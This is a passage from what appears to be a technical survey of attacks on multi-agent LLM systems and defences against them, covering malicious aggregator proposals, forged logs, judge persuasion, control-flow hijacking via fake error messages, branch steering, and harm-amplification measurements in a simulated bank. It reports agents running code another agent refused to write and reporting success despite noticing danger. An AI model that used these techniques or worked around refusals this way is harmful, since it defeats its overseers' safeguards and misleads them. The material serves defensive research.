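The other defences use embeddings to sort texts into two groups by meaning. Cluster & Filter sorts the three texts and discards the smaller group before the aggregator sees them. It raised accuracy from 44% to 82%, with only one call to the aggregator. Dropout & Cluster instead sorts the seven subset answers, and the aggregator writes a final answer from the larger group. It reached 80%. Cluster & Prompt keeps all the texts and tells the aggregator which group each belongs to. It reached only 55%, so discarding the smaller group worked much better than labelling it. On AlpacaEval, both defences that discard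 the smaller group restored the full score.

All four need a majority of agents to be honest, and the filters also assume that honest agents give similar answers. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* found attacks that lay closer to the centre than many honest answers did. The filters can also reject honest proposals. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) points out that an honest specialist may be the outlier because it saw something the others did not. If only one server agent can see that a disk is failing, Cluster & Filter may discard the only proposal that addresses the failure.

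### Newer aggregators

These experiments used models from 2024 and scored answers rather than actions. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested five newer aggregators, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacking agent argued with a worker about a short fictional passage. The worker then reported its conclusion to the aggregator, which saw neither the passage nor the argument. The aggregators gave the wrong answer in 94.7% to 98.0% of these trials. They made no errors in 780 trials with an honest worker, and none in 780 trials when they received the passage itself, even though the workers were still wrong.

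Each aggregator received a single report and had nothing to compare it with, so the high failure rate doesn't mean that these models accept answers too easily. The experiment does show that a stronger aggregator can't compensate for evidence missing from its input.

In *Agent Q-Mix* (2026), one of three agents deliberately gave wrong answers, which in that respect makes the setup closer to the Mixture-of-Agents layout. The agents ran OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Accuracy fell by 10 points in two existing multi-agent frameworks, by 8.6 in a debate system, and by 2.9 in the paper's own system, which learns which agents should communicate. These losses are closer to the whole-passage results than to the 48-point collapse. MMLU-Pro questions contain all the information needed to answer them, so every honest agent could check the wrong answers. Neither paper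 repeats the hardest earlier condition, in which competing agents each hold part of the evidence and the aggregator holds none.

Newer models may also be vulnerable to different kinds of lie than older ones. Wang and Mannby compared how 18 models responded to a forged document and to another agent's bare assertion. Claude Sonnet 5 switched to the wrong answer every time it saw the forgery and never because of an assertion. Meta's older Llama 3.3 70B switched 5% of the time after the forgery and 13% after the assertion. Models that resisted assertions tended to accept forgeries (a correlation of −0.76 across the 18 models). An attacker may therefore have more success against a current controller with a fabricated log entry than with a bare assertion.

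### Models that choose actions

Some agents use a language model to choose which action to run. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026), a judge model ranks several candidate actions on a computer screen, and the system runs the top one. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar selector for software engineering. In both cases the candidates come from models trying to complete the task, so the results don't show how the judge would treat a malicious candidate.

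Choosing among many candidates is harder than comparing two. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) asked judges to pick one verified agent run from a group that also contained four to seven flawed ones. The judges were less accurate than when they scored pairs, and the drop was largest when they had to compare long records of reasoning and tool use. Some drop is unavoidable, because the right candidate has to beat every rival. If it has an independent 90% chance of beating each of four rivals, it beats all four 66% of the time.

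Persuasion can make this worse. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, and all 14 judge models it tested frequently gave them inflated scores. Instructions to the judge removed only part of the effect. GPT-4o was the most robust, with scores up to 4.2% higher. An increase that small can change which proposal is selected when the top scores are close, though it would not be enough for a terrible proposal to win.

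The order of the candidates can also affect the choice, though estimates of the effect vary widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, puts position bias as high as 10 to 15 percentage points. In 15,000 five-way rankings, *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) found that a response's chance of coming first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position. In *Maya a1* (2026), rotating the options in three simple classification tasks changed a language model's choice on at most 2.4% of items. Differences in how hard the choices were may explain much of this variation. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, the bias is strongest when the candidates are close in quality. An attacker who can write a proposal nearly as convincing as the best honest one would therefore gain the most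 from a favourable position.

### Which remedies have been tested

Giving the aggregator the original evidence has the strongest direct support, but it works only if the evidence is sound. Wang and Mannby also planted forged records in a file store and had two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, answer questions from it. With one set of forgeries, Claude Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in 1 of 180 trials when it read the files itself, and in 75 when it delegated the reading to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Other forgeries fooled the stronger models directly. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted a false correction notice in 172 of 180 trials, even though the notice contained two clues that it was fake. Once the researchers removed those clues, Opus 5 accepted the notice in 175 trials. The evidence therefore needs to come from somewhere the attacker can't write to, such as a protected log.

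Reading everything again also loses much of the benefit of delegation. It takes less work for the orchestrator to require a quotation from the original record, which reduced errors from 15 in 40 trials to 3. Warning the orchestrator that the files might be unreliable reduced them to 1 in 40, but the sample is too small to show which method works better. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes judges that retrieve more evidence only when the record they have contains too little. This saves effort, but a judge might never search further if a lie comes with plenty of false evidence.

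Researchers have tested hiding who wrote each response in debates, but not with a controller that executes actions. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) found that removing names from responses made agents less likely to defer to a response because of who wrote it. A company can hide names from the model while ordinary code still tracks each agent's record. *MiniRep* (2026) weights each proposal by its current quality and the past performance of the agent that wrote it. Some of the paper's simulated attackers behaved well at first to build a reputation. Against those attackers, *MiniRep* scored higher than the best competing method in five of eight conditions and tied in two, but the paper doesn't test whether the differences could be due to chance.

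Randomizing the order takes little compute and stops an attacker from choosing a favourable position. It doesn't reduce the judge's bias, so a malicious proposal will sometimes get the best position by chance. Judging each pair in both orders and treating a changed verdict as a tie would catch many of those cases, but it would double the number of judgments. Technical details unrelated to order can also affect the choice. *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that reusing stored computations to save time often changed which candidate a judge selected, so a company should repeat its tests after turning on this kind of reuse.

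A fixed format leaves the attacker less room to persuade. A structured proposal might contain only an action ("restart"), a target ("server 12"), a reason from a standard list, and the number of a log entry, which the controller looks up for itself. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested part of this idea on 649 injection attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent. When agents passed messages in JSON, a format with named fields, 14.2% of the attacks still succeeded with that measure alone. Separating the agents' access to tools instead left 0.3% successful, and using both measures stopped every attack. These attackers controlled only content that an agent read. A compromised proposer fills in the fields itself, so a free-text field such as "justification" would restore most of its room to persuade.

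A language model that writes the summary may leave out the detail that would expose the lie. In the Claude Code experiment, Opus 5 noticed the forged record's missing provenance in all 180 trials when it read the files itself, but only 96 of Haiku's 180 reports mentioned it. A summary should therefore cite the original record.

A controller can also restrict when the judge may overrule the other agents. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) compared an unrestricted judge with a restricted one on 300 questions that required looking up facts. The unrestricted judge answered 15.7% correctly, barely more than the 15.3% from a majority vote. The restricted judge's preferred answer replaced the majority's only if it appeared word for word in the retrieved documents and the majority's did not. If neither answer appeared there, the system could use a separately checked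 answer that did. Accuracy rose to 17.3%, only five more correct answers than with the unrestricted judge. The study did not include an attacker, and an attacker who could plant text in the retrieved documents could satisfy the rule. Still, the rule restores some of the protection lost when a language model chooses freely, because a persuasive argument alone can no longer overturn the majority.

The last remedy is to limit the output to a list of permitted actions. The software-engineering selector already does something similar. It sees the candidate actions without the reasoning behind them and returns only the number of its choice, so it can't blend two proposals into a new one. But a short list doesn't stop an attacker from steering the choice. The QuALITY aggregator had only four options, and one opposer still led it to the wrong one on about half the questions. The list does guarantee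 that the result can be no worse than the most harmful action on it.

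## How a proposal can redirect the controller's workflow

A list of permitted actions limits what the controller can choose at a single step. But many controllers also decide which agent works next, based on what the previous agent reported. A compromised agent may then not need to beat any rival proposal, because a misleading report can be enough to make the controller call a more powerful agent. Security researchers call this control-flow hijacking, the use of content or messages to change which agent or tool the system invokes next.

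### Data and control in the same text

Suppose the server company's controller asks an agent to read a support ticket. The agent might reply that a customer's website has been slow since Tuesday, which is data it found. It might also say that it couldn't open the attachment. The controller uses statements like this to decide what to do next, and it might respond by calling an agent with more tools. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, call such status reports, error messages and progress updates metadata.

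Conventional computer systems keep instructions separate from data. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) explains how agents built on language models lose this separation. The text of an email enters the model's context with the same authority as the user's instructions, and the agent has no way to mark it as data. An orchestrator has the same problem with the reports it receives. If a ticket contains a sentence that resembles an error message, and the agent reading the ticket repeats it in its report, the orchestrator may treat it as a real error.

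### From a file to a code-executing agent

In the simplest case that Triedman and colleagues describe, a user asks the system to show the contents of a file, such as a saved email attachment. The orchestrator passes the request to a file-reading agent. The file contains a malicious program and text that imitates a failure notice from the reading tool. The agent reports this notice as its result. The orchestrator now has a failed step and an apparent way to fix it, so it calls the code-executing agent, which runs the program.

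Every agent did its usual job. The file-reading agent reported what it saw, and the orchestrator tried to recover from an error, which is one of an orchestrator's main purposes. The code-executing agent received its request from the orchestrator, with no sign that a stranger's file had prompted it. Triedman and colleagues classify this as a confused deputy problem. Reviewing the file-reading agent's permissions would not reveal the danger, because that agent cannot run code.

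### How often the attack worked

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with near-default settings. AutoGen offers several orchestrators. Magentic-One chooses the next agent and keeps a ledger of the task, Selector chooses the next agent without a ledger, and Round Robin calls the agents in a fixed order.

In the main test, a user asked about a web page that led the system to download a malicious file. The attack counted as successful if the system reached the point of running the attacker's program. The researchers combined three false error messages with two wordings of the user's request and ran each combination 10 times, so each percentage below comes from 60 runs.

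| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI, default | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper's headline success rates, averaged across models, range from 45% to 64%, but simple averages of these rows range from 49% to 77%. For AutoGen, the paper seems to have swapped the averages for this test with those for a test on local files. The attack succeeded less often in other forms. Its average success rate against AutoGen was about 20% when the web page held both the false message and the program, and about 30% when the page showed the message only as an image.

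Using a model that often refuses harmful requests did not protect the system. When the researchers asked directly for the malicious code, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time, and the systems using it never ran the code. But the hijacking attack succeeded in 58% to 90% of runs with GPT-4o. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program, so the file-reading agent wrote its own version with a warning not to run it, and the code executor ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognized the danger and put warnings in the code, but still reported success to the orchestrator.

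These are individual logs, so they don't show how often systems work around a refusal. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (2025), which also used GPT-4o agents, found that orchestrators infrequently overrode a subagent's refusal. But the logs do show that an orchestrator may treat a refusal as one more failed step and look for another way to finish the task.

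Triedman and colleagues also tried three prompt-injection templates from earlier research, which succeeded in at most 1% of runs. They conclude that control-flow hijacking is a separate threat. However, the false error messages may have succeeded more often partly because the researchers wrote them for this kind of system.

### Newer models and a commercial service

The models in these tests date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) has the same limitation, because its six-agent system for analysing financial documents runs on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.

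There is some evidence that newer orchestrators still accept reports too readily. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* includes a log in which the newer Minimax-M3 model acts as the orchestrator. A user asked it to free disk space with an installed tool whose script contained hidden destructive commands. The orchestrator listed the tool's files without opening the script, then gave the whole job to another agent, which ran the script. The orchestrator accepted that agent's report of success without asking for verification. This is a single run, and the orchestrator failed to check the report but was not redirected by it.

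A more capable orchestrator can make an attack more likely to succeed. Triedman and colleagues tested data theft on Crew AI and found that replacing a GPT-4o mini orchestrator with the stronger GPT-4o raised the attack's success rate in all four comparisons that kept the other agents' model the same. The largest increase was from 42% to 65%. The researchers suggest that a better orchestrator completes a long series of steps more reliably, even when those steps serve an attacker.

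Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined Amazon Bedrock in *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*. Bedrock is a commercial service that lets customers build multi-agent applications in two modes. In one, a supervisor breaks up every request and delegates the parts. In the other, a router sends simple requests straight to a specialist and passes the rest to the supervisor. Unit 42 used Amazon's sample energy-management application, which has a supervisor and three specialists, all running Amazon's Nova Premier model.

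The attacker in this study is a user of the application's chatbot, not the author of a file or web page. Unit 42 first worked out which mode the application used, then got the supervisor to describe the specialists, and finally sent instructions through the supervisor or router to a chosen specialist. One specialist created a support ticket asking for a refund and free credits for the attacker, although its ticket tool was meant only for solar-panel problems that the specialist could not resolve automatically.

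Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. Amazon replied that Bedrock's built-in protections (a preliminary check of each request and a filter called a Guardrail) stop the attacks. Unit 42 had left both off during its tests, and confirmed that turning on the Guardrail blocked every attack it had demonstrated. The study therefore shows a risk to applications without these protections, but doesn't give a success rate. Amazon's reply covers the attacks as Unit 42 wrote them, and an attacker who knew about the filter could keep rewording the request. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that such filters make attacks harder but don't guarantee that they fail.

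### Fixing the workflow before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prefer designs in which untrusted text can't trigger a consequential action even if it fools the model. In one such design, plan-then-execute, an agent writes a fixed list of tool calls from the user's request alone, before it reads any outside content. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a boss, the plan is to read today's calendar and email the result to the boss's address. Malicious text in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient. In the file example, the plan would contain only the reading step, so a false error message could not lead to a call to the code-executing agent.

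A plan constrains an agent only if ordinary code enforces it. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) notes that in current implementations the plan is just text in the model's context, which the model can ignore. In 56 of the execution logs the paper sampled (38.1%), an agent stopped before finishing its plan. In the paper's example, the agent gave an unsupported answer after a failed search and skipped the remaining five steps. The 38.1% is better read as evidence that such plans constrain agents only loosely than as an attack success rate.

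The plan must also leave out agents that the task doesn't need. Round Robin's fixed order did not protect AutoGen, probably because the code executor had a turn in every task and could see some of what earlier agents had written.

*Twin Agent* (2026) notes that a fixed plan can't incorporate information that emerges only during execution, unless the system allows replanning or some restricted feedback. But if the planner reads the new information directly, the attacker can influence the new plan.

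*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) measures the trade-offs for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner never sees the screen, so it has to prepare in advance for different situations, such as a website that shows a cookie notice. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo, a benchmark with simpler, well-defined tools. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, leading models kept at most 57% of their performance under this system, although some small open-source models improved by up to 19%.

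An orchestrator that follows a plan mechanically may carry out a bad one. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* partly attributes Magentic's results to this, because Magentic's orchestrator delegates tasks from a prepared plan without reconsidering the purpose. In tests with SafeArena, a benchmark of harmful web tasks, the paper classified 66% of Magentic's runs as harmful execution that nothing stopped.

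### A graph of permitted transitions

A less rigid option is to specify which agent or tool may follow which, and let the controller choose among those transitions as the work proceeds. Such a design should have control-flow integrity, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) defines as keeping a multi-agent system's execution within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may influence which existing branch the system takes, but can't add new branches.

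*Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2025) introduces ControlValve, which applies this idea by generating a graph of the permitted transitions between agents and blocking any execution that departs from it. ControlValve also generates rules for each call to an agent, because a permitted transition can still be wrong in a particular context. The same paper shows that attackers can evade defences that ask a language model whether each step fits the user's goal. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) describes AgentFlow, which has a monitor that enforces rules about whole paths as well as single transitions.

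Rules about paths matter because transitions that are each reasonable can together form an unsafe path. Suppose the server company sometimes sends a ticket reader's report to a scheduling agent, and sometimes has the scheduling agent call the patch installer. A single graph for the whole company would permit both transitions, and therefore a path from any ticket to the installer. The company could instead use a separate graph for each kind of task, so that a request to summarize tickets never permits a call to the installer. Somebody would then have to write or check more graphs, and an unusual but legitimate task may need a transition that its graph lacks.

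### Separating the planner from the reader

The dual LLM pattern, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues credit to the programmer Simon Willison, divides the work between two language models. A privileged model plans and can use tools but never reads untrusted content. That content goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The quarantined model's answer goes into a named variable, and the privileged model can specify where the variable goes without seeing its contents. An ordinary program inserts the value when a tool needs it.

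This prevents the privileged model from making decisions based on what the other model read. But an agent that fixes software bugs, for example, needs some information about the bug report. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows the quarantined model to send back whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. For a bug report, it can send the number of a file, the first and last lines of the suspicious code, and a category of bug. None of these fields can hold a sentence, such as an instruction to install a program.

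Jacob and colleagues tested this design on shopping, scheduling and bug-fixing agents, and prompt-injection success fell to zero on all three. The researchers explicitly exclude attacks that supply false information. In the shopping task, the quarantined model gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for relevance. The privileged model receives the median of each score, which limits the effect of a single fake review.

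The controller can also use typed fields for its own routing, as in Zhang and colleagues' review-writing system, which has a separate control channel. In tests without an attacker, no run finished properly when automatic prompt rewriting could alter the routing instructions, but every run did with the separate channel.

*L3M* (2026) calculates the maximum information a web page can communicate through such a field. Its quarantined reader can return one of three words, so each call gives the page at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of influence, provided the timing and failures of the call reveal nothing further. This limit applies to each call, so over 20 calls an attacker could produce up to 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) different sequences. Even one word can cause harm if the controller restarts a server whenever the reader returns "urgent".

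### A false value on a permitted route

None of these designs ensures that the values passing through it are true. In the calendar example, a malicious entry can't add a step, but it can rewrite the whole body of the email to the boss. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reaches the same result in a formal model of the dual LLM pattern. An injection can't add a tool call, but it can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. In one of the paper's examples, the injected text makes the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply, and the plan's next step sends that reply.

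The server company could have the same problem with a plan to read a ticket, extract the faulty server's number and restart that server. Suppose a compromised reader returns 112 instead of 12. The number has the right type, the restart is in the plan, and the transition is permitted, so the controller restarts server 112, which runs the payment system.

When a plan contains branches, a false value can also determine which one the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan already includes a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and opens the attacker's website while still following the plan.

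*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard agent with a dual LLM agent on 74 attacks. The attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against the standard agent, which used a small open model, and 89.5% against the dual LLM agent, which used GPT-5 as its planner and the same small model as its reader. Separating the planner from the reader therefore gave very little protection against false observations, even with a much stronger planner.

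Their own system, COBRA, attaches limits to each branch before the agent reads anything. A branch might permit requests only to a particular website, or payments only to a particular account. If neither the user's request nor an approved source supplies a critical value, COBRA asks the user for it in advance. None of the benchmark's 199 attacks succeeded, and COBRA kept 97% of the dual LLM agent's performance on harmless tasks. However, the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the action breaks the limits in force, so the result shows that COBRA enforces its limits, not that it blocks harmful values within them. For example, if the company's plan permits restarts on all 200 servers, COBRA still accepts the false value 112.

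A stricter approach is to keep any value from an untrusted source out of sensitive actions. *SPA* (2026) measured how this affects task completion on AgentDojo. An agent that planned before reading completed 53.0% of its tasks, and only 4 of 949 attacks succeeded. Adding information-flow control, which restricts where data can go according to its source, stopped those four attacks but lowered task completion to 29.0%. About 53% of runs ended because the system rejected the plan, typically for using untrusted output as an input to a more trusted tool. Legitimate work often requires using untrusted output this way. The server company needs the ticket to identify the faulty server, and a rule based only on the source would reject the number 12 along with the number 112.

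## Measuring amplification and checking agents' outputs

A controller can compare a server number with the ticket it came from, even if it can't judge the number by its source. If the ticket names server 12 and the agent that read it reports 112, the controller can stop before restarting anything. Checks like this take time and block some legitimate work, so a designer needs to know how much damage an unchecked false report does. Researchers have tried to measure this as "amplification", but they use the word for several different quantities.

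### A simulated bank

In *HARP*, Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026) built a simulated financial service with seven specialist agents for policy, risk, fraud, compliance, customer service, market analysis and portfolio management. A router decides which specialist to call next, but it must follow a set order for sensitive requests. For a money transfer, the policy, risk, fraud and compliance agents each check the request. A decision engine then uses their findings to approve or reject the transfer. If it approves, the customer-service agent sends the money.

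The decision engine combines several reports into a yes or no instead of choosing among rival proposals. It is instructed to stop the transfer if any report finds a policy violation, a compliance problem, or a medium or higher level of risk or fraud. A compromised agent therefore can't outvote an honest objection, but it can withhold its own objection when no other agent would have raised one. Rahman and colleagues call the engine deterministic, but it runs on the language model GPT-4o mini, as do the router and the specialists, so the same reports may not always produce the same decision.

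The researchers ran each request twice from the same copy of the bank's database, once normally and once with an attack. The attack software could alter the text of a request, what an agent sent to a tool, what the tool returned, or the agent's final report. It logged each change in a place the agents couldn't see. Each of the 12 scenarios had 100 requests, 50 of which were meant to trigger the attack.

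In one reported run, a customer asks to move $3,875 from account A041 to account A049. The database lists the customer as medium risk, which should be enough to stop the transfer. A compromised risk agent reads that record and reports low risk. The compliance agent, also compromised, retrieves the same record and reports no issues. The decision engine approves the transfer, and a compromised customer-service agent sends the money to account A102 while telling the customer that it went to A049.

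Nothing in the final message would alert the customer. Even when only one specialist was compromised, about 98% of the manipulations were not visible in the final answer. A check therefore has to examine what the agents did before that answer was produced.

### Local and global harm

To measure how far an attack spreads, Rahman and colleagues compare each agent's output in the attacked run with its output in the clean run. A rule-based score covers changes in numbers, account names, wording, and whether the agent approved, rejected or blocked the request. They average this score with the scores of two AI judges. The result is the agent's deviation, and they define three quantities from it:

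- **Local harm** is the total deviation of the agents that the attacker targeted.
- **Global harm** is the total deviation of all the agents that took part.
- **Harm amplification** is global harm divided by local harm.

In one scenario, a compromised market analyst reports a stock price that is too high. Local harm was 0.16 and global harm was 0.55, so the ratio of global to local harm was 0.55 / 0.16 = 3.438.

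They also score the impact of each run from 0 to 1. Half of this score comes from AI judges and half from fixed criteria, such as whether the system used the right account and reported the outcome truthfully. The next table gives the averages with no defence. Each ratio is the average of the ratios from three scenarios, so it differs slightly from average global harm divided by average local harm.

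| Attack | Attack success | Local harm | Global harm | Ratio | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One compromised specialist | 58.00% | 0.22 | 0.87 | 3.91 | 0.18 |
| Colluding specialists | 68.67% | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.47 | 0.30 |
| Corrupted shared context | 70.67% | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.64 | 0.33 |

In the last row, the agents are honest but read the same falsified material. The single compromised specialist has by far the highest ratio, but it comes last on attack success, global harm and impact. A company that ranked threats by their ratios would therefore put the least damaging of the three first. (Attacks that wait before acting had the highest impact of all, at 0.49.)

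### Why a false risk rating did more than a false price

The three single-specialist scenarios had very different results. The attack using a false stock price succeeded in 44% of runs, with an impact of 0.05. The attack in which the risk agent understated a risk succeeded in 88% of runs, with an impact of 0.31 and a ratio of 4.62.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to how the system uses each piece of information. A false price appears as a wrong fact in an answer, whereas the system uses a risk rating as evidence for a decision. The decision engine should reject a transfer rated medium but can approve one rated low, so changing the rating by one step can reverse the outcome. Rahman and colleagues recommend that the system respond to small changes near such a threshold with further checks or a refusal to decide, instead of immediate approval. The server company would have the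 same weakness if its controller ran any action that one agent had rated "safe".

This explanation is plausible, but the two scenarios differ in the number of agents involved as well as the kind of lie. A question about a stock price needs only a few agents, while a transfer goes through five specialists. More agents produce more outputs that can differ from the clean run, so global harm would tend to be higher for the transfer even if the two lies were equally influential.

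The impact score also needs careful interpretation because it measures how well the whole process went, not how much money the customer lost. In the third scenario, a compromised customer-service agent stole money by sending it to the wrong account, but impact was only 0.17, compared with 0.11 in the clean runs. A run that follows every procedure and then pays the wrong person still gets points for consulting the right specialists and reaching a proper decision.

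### What the ratio leaves out

Global harm includes local harm, so the ratio can be rewritten as:

**harm amplification = 1 + (deviation of untargeted agents / deviation of targeted agents)**

It can't fall below 1, however well a system contains an attack. (Rahman and colleagues report one value of 0.993, so at least one of their figures doesn't follow the definition exactly.)

An attack can do a lot of damage even when the ratio is 1. Suppose a compromised server agent gets the controller to wipe the logs on all 200 servers, while the four honest agents write the same proposals as they would have without the attack. The compromised agent could have wiped the logs on only 10 servers by itself, so the controller has multiplied the damage by 20. But the ratio measures how much the other agents' outputs change, and these haven't changed, so the ratio is 1 if it counts only the five proposers.

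The ratio also tends to shrink as the attacker targets more agents. If n agents take part, k of them are targeted, and all n deviate equally, the ratio is n / k. With five specialists, the expected ratio is 5 for one target and about 1.7 for three. The measured ratios follow this pattern fairly closely. They were 4.62 and 3.66 in the risk and transfer scenarios, which targeted one specialist, and 1.48 and 1.85 in the two collusion scenarios, which targeted three.

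Dividing the remaining deviation among the untargeted specialists removes most of this effect. If all five specialists took part each time, the untargeted ones deviated by similar amounts on average, about 0.2 each when one specialist was compromised and about 0.25 each when three were. The claim that a single compromised specialist produces the strongest amplification therefore depends largely on how many agents are in the denominator.

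The deviation score counts changes in wording, but language models often word the same answer differently from one run to the next. The definition doesn't subtract the deviation between two clean runs, so some of the "harm" among honest agents may be ordinary variation.

One reason to suspect this is that the router's instructions tell it to give each specialist only its own part of the task. In the transfer to A102, the router asked the fraud agent only to investigate account A041 and didn't mention the risk rating. A false rating can't directly change the output of an agent that never receives it, although it might do so indirectly, through shared memory or by changing which agents the router calls. Running the clean version twice would show how much deviation occurs without an attack.

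The finding that a false rating is dangerous still holds, because the rating reaches the decision engine, which may approve the transfer even if no other specialist is misled. In that case, the harm would come from one agent's influence over the decision, and calling it "propagation" would be misleading.

### Comparing five defence settings

Rahman and colleagues tested the system with no defence and with four defences. The prompt sandwich surrounds an agent's instructions with reminders to distrust outside content. LlamaFirewall and ToolSafe each use a language model to check an agent's action before it runs. IntegrityGuard, which the researchers designed, uses a language model to check an agent's work after the agent has finished.

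The next table covers the three scenarios with one compromised specialist. Benign utility is the share of harmless requests that the system still handled properly. Time and tokens (the units of text that language models process, which largely determine the cost of running them) are relative to the system with no defence.

| Defence | Attack success | Benign utility | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
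| None | 58.00% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prompt sandwich | 56.67% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| ToolSafe | 46.67% | 92.67% | 1.49 | 1.08 |
| LlamaFirewall | 32.67% | 70.00% | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| IntegrityGuard | 25.33% | 67.33% | 0.94 | 1.80 |

The prompt sandwich stopped only two more attacks out of 150, which could easily be chance. It tells an agent to ignore suspicious instructions, but no instruction to the agent can prevent the attack software from directly altering the agent's data or its finished report.

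LlamaFirewall stopped more attacks than ToolSafe but also interfered with far more legitimate requests. The reason isn't clear, because the paper gives identical instructions for the two guards. Unlike ToolSafe, LlamaFirewall blocks an action by default when its guard model returns a badly formatted answer, which could explain some of the interference.

IntegrityGuard receives the agent's task, a record of every tool call and its result, and the agent's final report. It blocks the report if it finds one of three problems:

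1. The agent worked on a different account from the one assigned and presented the result as if it were about the right one.
2. The report contradicts what a tool returned about the same account.
3. The agent followed an injected instruction.

If the agent has already reported the problem, IntegrityGuard lets the report through and leaves the decision to the rest of the system. It also lets a report through when the evidence is unclear. Blocking a report ends the run, which probably explains why the system was slightly faster with IntegrityGuard despite using 80% more tokens. The router had an extra instruction to call as few agents as possible, so IntegrityGuard may not have caused all of the measured changes.

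Attack success fell from 44% to 6% for the false price and from 42% to 20% for the redirected transfer, but the false risk rating still succeeded 50% of the time, down from 88%. The guard's instructions may partly explain why that attack still worked so often. Their example of a false risk report describes a high or critical risk as low, but an attacker only has to change medium to low to get past the decision engine. A guard told to act only on strong evidence may treat that as a minor difference.

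IntegrityGuard did better against several compromised agents than against one. Attack success fell to 12% for collusion and 4.67% for corrupted shared context, with benign utility of 60% and 67.33% respectively. More false reports give the guard more chances to find one, and a single block ends the run. This advantage doesn't apply to the main concern here, a single compromised agent that crafts its false reports carefully.

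### What IntegrityGuard costs

In the single-specialist tests, IntegrityGuard stopped 49 more attacks than the undefended system, and 49 legitimate requests failed. That one-to-one ratio depends on half of the test requests being attacks. If one request in 1,000 were an attack in real use, the same rates would stop about 33 more attacks per 100,000 requests and disrupt about 32,600 legitimate requests, or nearly 1,000 for every additional attack stopped. A bank might accept that many disruptions for very large transfers if a person could quickly review each blocked one, but probably not for every request.

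Another problem is that IntegrityGuard examines the customer-service agent's work only after the agent has called the tool that sends money. It may detect that the money went to A102 instead of A049, but by then the transfer has taken place. Rahman and colleagues would still count the attack as unsuccessful because the guard blocked the run. An action that can't be undone has to be checked against the task before the tool runs.

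They count an attack as successful if it was triggered, the system completed the task with a valid response, and neither the general response check nor the defence blocked it. This doesn't require any real damage, so a false stock price can count even if nobody trades on it. The 58% success rate therefore doesn't mean that 58% of runs ended in a wrong transfer.

The harm ratio can be misleading here too. In the stock-price scenario, it fell from 3.438 to 1.523 with IntegrityGuard because measured local harm rose from 0.16 to 0.36, while global harm stayed at 0.55. IntegrityGuard replaces a suspicious report with a blocking message that differs greatly from the clean report, so the rise in local harm probably came from the guard's own intervention, not the compromised agent. The fall in attack success from 44% to 6% is better evidence that the guard worked.

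Success rates from different papers are even harder to compare. Yang and colleagues reviewed 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems and found that 13 calculated an attack success rate, but these differed in how they defined success and what they counted. A rate of 60% might refer to messages in one paper and complete runs in another. Yang and colleagues recommend naming the unit, as in "per-message" or "per-run" success, and measuring stages separately when a claim is about how an attack spreads.

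The tests also excluded attackers who adapt to the defence. IntegrityGuard reads the compromised agent's final report, so an attacker could include an explanation meant to make the guard treat a contradiction as harmless. The guard can't detect a tool result that the attacker has falsified, because an honest agent's report will match it.

### Checking a message before delivery

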